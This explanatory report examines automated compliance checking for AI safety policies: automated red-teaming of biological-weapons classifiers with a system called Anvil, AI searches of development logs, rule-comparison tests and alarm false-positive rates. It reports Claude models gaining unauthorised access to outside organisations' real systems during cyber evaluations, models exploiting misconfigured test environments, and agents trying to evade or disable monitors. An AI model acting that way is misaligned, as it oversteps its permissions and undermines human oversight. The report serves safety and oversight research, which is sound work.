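Automation might have caught three of the four, though this is a hindsight judgement. Automatic checks are worth having even for simple deadlines because they cost little to run and leave experts more time for harder questions.

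A company could quite easily measure how much time automatic checks save. It could have staff and software check the same records, some with planted errors, then compare how many errors each found and how long each took. The software's time should include the time people spend writing and maintaining the checks and dealing with false alarms.

### What software can't judge

Software could check compliance with several rules in Anthropic's current policy using little more than a calendar and an access list. These rules include the deadline for Risk Reports, the limit on how old their information can be, and the minimum number of employees who must receive the full version.

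The rule on when to publish a separate analysis depends on whether a model is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones. Software can't judge that, but it can block a release until a named person has answered the question and given reasons. This makes the question harder to overlook, and reviewers can later examine the answer.

A program also can't check whether a threat model is right. It can confirm that staff tested a model on all the listed routes to a biological weapon, but not whether an attacker would use a route that isn't on the list. Deciding what to test, where to set a threshold and how much risk to accept requires knowledge of the world outside the company, and people must be accountable for those decisions.

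An automatic check can make an obsolete rule harder to notice. With the fourfold trigger, growth could have stayed at 2x in 2025 while reinforcement learning after the initial training made the model far more capable. The program would have reported "current" every night until the six months ran out. Anthropic used calendar time for these later improvements because it could not measure them precisely.

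An automatic check can also miss a failure when its list of things to check is incomplete. If a nightly check had covered only Anthropic's customer platforms, it could have reported that every filter was working throughout the 11 months when the biological weapons filters were off on the contractors' platforms.

A check can also keep running after the policy has dropped the rule it enforces. A program written in 2024 could still be testing for fourfold growth today, although the policy no longer mentions it. To prevent this, each check should record which version of the policy it comes from, and after a revision the gate should stay closed until the owner has confirmed or changed the check. Each check also needs an expiry date, in case nobody revises the policy. On that date, someone other than the owner should ask whether a dangerous model could still pass, and try to construct an example.

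## Using AI models to test safeguards and review compliance

A fixed program can't tell whether someone's reasons for a release make sense. A language model can read the reasons and the test results behind them, and give an opinion. It can also get through millions of records that no team of people could read. This makes three uses possible:

| Use | Input | The model's task | Output | What people still decide |
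|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing safeguards | A protected model and questions it should refuse | Get it to answer | Successful jailbreaks, graded by severity | What to fix, and whether to release the model |
| Searching development records | Logs, transcripts and approvals | Look for signs of a breach | A list of suspicious records | Whether a breach happened, and what to do about it |
| Comparing documents or conduct with a rule | The rule and the material to check | Judge whether they match | A verdict with reasons | What an unclear rule means, and whether to allow an exception |

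Any of these outputs may be wrong. A false report of a jailbreak is the easiest error to catch, because staff can resend the request and read the answer, while a wrong judgment about an ambiguous rule is the hardest.

### Automated red-teaming and the bug bounties

When Anthropic set a goal of matching its bug bounties, it had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The bounties could not simulate the most sophisticated attackers, and the company wanted to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams.

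In October, Anthropic reported that its automated system had beaten the best human bounty submission in 23 of 24 question-classifier pairs and matched it in the other. The pairs covered eight questions and three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

Anthropic published the fuller account it had promised in mid-November. The system is called Anvil and is built on Claude, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In one of the bounties, people had worked for over seven weeks, 430 hours in total, and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

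People still found things that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the human and automated attempts into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used six. Anvil therefore missed 18 of the 48 human strategies, or more than a third. Many of these were fairly weak, with a median score of 0.38 compared with 0.65 for Anvil's own six. But a strategy that is weak against one classifier may work better against the next, so Anthropic would lose something if it stopped running bounties. (The counts are approximate, since they depend on the samples and on Claude's sorting.)

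In this self-reported comparison, Anvil clearly did better on severity and speed, but not on variety. Anthropic had said it would judge whether the findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which left it to decide how much each of the three counted.

The conditions weren't equal either, because researchers can give Anvil starting strategies, some of which may come from earlier human work. Anvil also needs a version of Claude without the usual safeguards. When Anthropic switched them on, they stopped up to 97 per cent of Anvil's sessions. The result is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic can find before a release than of what an outsider could do with an ordinary Claude account. An outside evaluator would need Anthropic's help to reproduce it.

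Results also depend on how success is defined. In a separate test of cybersecurity safeguards, outside experts reported getting past them in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried. Anthropic discounted nine of these because the protected model had not carried out every step itself. Under that rule, Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations. The rule makes sense for measuring one safeguard in isolation, but Anthropic should count those nine when it estimates the danger, because a real attacker wouldn't care which steps the protected model had done.

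Anvil also makes earlier reassurances look weaker. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reported that over 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no single attack that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Both results can be true, because one attack that works on every question is harder to find than a separate attack for each, and the classifiers may have changed. But hours of human effort now look like a poor measure of a filter's security, for much the same reason that 1 per cent of compute was a poor measure of elicitation.

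Anthropic has also used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop its models from revealing their hidden reasoning. When it replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5 to 0.4 per cent. In real traffic to Claude Opus 5, the share of extraction attempts that succeeded fell from 18.6 to 8.1 per cent. 智东西 notes that Anthropic made other improvements over the same period and doesn't credit Anvil with the whole fall. The replayed attacks alone would have overstated how well the classifiers work in real use.

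### Searching records for breaches

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything contractors had written in conversations held while the company's biological weapons filters were off.

The search flagged 1,197 transcripts, or roughly nine per million exchanges. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 200 hours, which a small team can manage. Nobody could have read the full set. But the number of flags doesn't show how much the model missed.

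Evidence of a problem can also go unnoticed until someone looks for it. In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. It found the evidence by reviewing its own transcripts, and it began that review only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. A routine search, by people or software, might have found the break-ins sooner.

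Reviews can also find near misses. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found that no model had broken out to reach unauthorised outside resources. But eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that models had exploited several badly configured test environments. Staff could fix those environments before anything worse happened.

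Anthropic wants to make such searches routine. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models. The goal was still open when Anthropic updated its Roadmap on 19 October.

By the same date, Anthropic hopes to have a system that investigates attacks on some of its products with "minimal or no human involvement". A model could reasonably collect the evidence for compliance reviews in this way too. A person should still decide whether a colleague has broken a rule, because the colleague may have an explanation that isn't in the records.

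Claude also reviews its own conversations with users immediately after it answers. The method costs little to run, and a company could use something similar on development records. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

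These figures measure agreement with another automated system. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job. If the more expensive classifier is one of these, two versions of Claude could miss the same harmful conversation, and the 78 per cent figure would not change.

### Comparing conduct with a written rule

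Some of the best evidence on whether models can check compliance with a rule comes from software. A logic bug is a fault that makes a program break a rule it is supposed to follow. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 the code for 21 known bugs, sometimes with the rule and sometimes without. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for the two most successful methods:

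| Method | Bugs found with the rule | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about whether the code is correct | 21 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Reviewing the code and testing suspicions | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 |

Writing the rule down made a large difference. A safety framework often relies on intentions its writers never put in the text, as in OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. A model given only the published text could easily have reached a different verdict from OpenAI's staff, and that disagreement would have been useful.

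Some of the models may have remembered the bugs. When Anthropic asked about the bugs without showing any code, Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten that had been public by the end of 2024. But newer models also did better on the nine bugs that no model recalled. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found none of these and Mythos 5.2 found five. A similar problem could affect policy reviews. A model may remember an old version of a much-discussed framework and check against that, so the reviewer should always give it the current text.

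The bug tests also had an answer key that a policy review lacks. Anthropic could run the repaired and unrepaired programs on the same input and see whether they behaved differently. For a safety framework, experts have to supply the right answer, and they don't always agree. In Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledge, two researchers gave the same answer in 76 per cent of cases. If each of them said "yes" about half the time, they would have agreed in 50 per cent of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, would be:

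(0.76 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two researchers agreed 76 per cent of the time, so a model that agreed with one of them that often would do as well as the other. The model's score would look poor if it were reported without the human figure.

A company that wants a model to review compliance should first have several experts judge the same cases. It should count missed breaches and false accusations separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake the model makes. Recording the cause of each error, such as an overlooked exception or an outdated definition, would also help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic gives similar advice for safety tests, recommending that developers check AI graders against human experts and report the statistical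 uncertainty.

### O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect "automated compliance", in which future AI systems carry out many compliance tasks cheaply and autonomously. Their argument is about law, but it also applies to voluntary rules that a company puts off because they would take too much staff time.

Governments may burden companies with rules that cost more than they are worth if they regulate early, but may fail to prevent harm if they wait. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest having regulations take effect only once AI tools can reliably do the compliance work. Lawmakers could then pass a demanding rule now, and companies would not have to follow it until complying had become easy.

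The copy of the article published by LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists tasks that AI could help with, including maintaining cybersecurity safeguards, running safety benchmarks and completing transparency reports. The authors also hope that AI will improve the information companies give regulators, which is often inaccurate or out of date. They admit that nobody knows when this will be possible or how quickly costs will fall, so the trade-off remains for now.

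Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, argues that AI will reduce the cost of compliance to almost nothing. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automation will be the only feasible way to comply, because AI systems are too large and change too often for manual methods to keep up.

The proposal suits tasks with a clear result, such as running a benchmark and reporting the score, better than it suits the most important judgements. If a rule on catastrophic risk took effect only once AI could reliably apply it, the models it was meant to control might already exist by then.

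Someone would also have to decide when the tools were good enough. AI companies would have to follow the rules and would probably supply the tools too, so a company could postpone a rule by arguing that its own tools weren't reliable yet. An independent body could prevent this by testing the tools on cases the companies hadn't seen.

Reports that take less work to write may also be less useful. At Anthropic, staff thought harder about exemptions from the jailbreak classifiers because they would have to justify them in the next public update. If a model writes the justification in a minute, staff have much less reason to think the exemption through, and procedural compliance becomes much easier than substantive compliance. A company could keep some of the benefit by having the model gather the facts and the person who made the decision write the reasons.

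### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 changes to its systems, ten of which break a rule, and a model checks them all. It catches nine of the ten breaches but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other changes, or about 50.

- True alarms: 90 per cent of 10 = 9
- False alarms: 5 per cent of 990 = 49.5, or about 50

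Only 9 of about 59 alarms are real, or 15 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of changes that break a rule, *s* the share of breaches the model catches and *f* the share of harmless changes it flags, the proportion of real alarms is:

*p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Small changes to the invented checker have very different effects:

| Checker | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
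|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Catches every breach | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 9 | 9.9 | 48% |
| Original, plus a second check that keeps 90% of true alarms and rejects 80% of false ones | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than catching the last remaining breach. The second check also helps, though it discards one in ten true alarms.

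The number of false alarms depends on how many items are reviewed as well as on the error rate. If the 1 per cent reported for Claude's review of its own conversations means that Claude flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations, a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. The contractor search flagged only about nine transcripts per million exchanges, so it must have been far more selective. That made the results manageable, but the search may have missed more of what it was looking for.

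Any claim about an AI checker should include its false-positive rate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, criticised Anthropic for omitting this rate from an earlier claim about security, according to the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*.

Staff would spend about 25 hours dismissing the 50 false alarms in the example if each took the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for a serious alert.

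People who see mostly false alarms tend to stop looking carefully, which hospitals and security teams call alert fatigue. If the model caught nine of ten breaches but staff dismissed a third of those alarms, only six breaches would lead to action. A company therefore has to measure the reviewers and the model together. It could add a few known breaches to the queue each month and track how many staff dismiss, and how this changes as the number of alarms rises. A sudden fall in the time staff spend on each alarm would be another warning sign.

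### When a company's own model checks the company

Two copies of one AI model are likely to miss mostly the same breaches, which makes the second copy less useful as a check. If two checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 breaches, about 10 will escape both when their mistakes are unrelated, compared with all 100 when their mistakes are identical.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations partly to motivated reasoning by its models, so a Claude model that reviews the transcripts might find the same bad excuse convincing.

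Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes Claude's review of the chapter on misalignment, according to the published contents list. If Claude points out a specific error, staff can check it, so it doesn't matter who noticed it. Claude's approval would be weak evidence that the chapter is sound, because a misaligned model would also have a reason to approve it.

The company also chooses what the model sees and how to phrase the question. The wording of the survey behind the February Risk Report may have steered the staff who answered it, and a prompt can steer a model in the same way. An outside evaluator should therefore be able to read the prompt and rerun the check with different wording.

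One remedy is to use a model from another developer. Companies won't want to send confidential records to a competitor, but they could run a model with openly available weights on their own computers. That model would probably share fewer mistakes with the company's own model, but it would still share some because developers train their models on much of the same public text.

Companies can also test the systems that monitor their AI models. OpenAI has tried its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Recorded incidents are especially useful because nobody designed them to suit the monitor, but they leave out any that went unnoticed.

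Another precaution is to keep some test cases secret from the model doing the safety work. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had GPT-6.1 Sol improve the safety of a small open model. They withheld 337 questions until GPT-6.1 Sol had chosen the final version, so it couldn't tune the result to them. But GPT-6 Luna, also from OpenAI, graded the answers during development, so the two may have shared errors about which answers are safe.

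People outside the company remain the best protection against blind spots that all the models share. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have found a range of weaknesses in the company's classifiers, before and after release. The testers depended on Anthropic for access but came up with their own ideas about what to try.

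The person who acts on an alarm can also come from outside the company. Anthropic already offers business customers a service that automatically looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, which the customer's security team then investigates. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations. When monitoring its own development records, Anthropic could send each alarm to its managers and to the METR team in its offices at the same time. A manager could still decide that an alarm was false, but someone outside the company would know about it.
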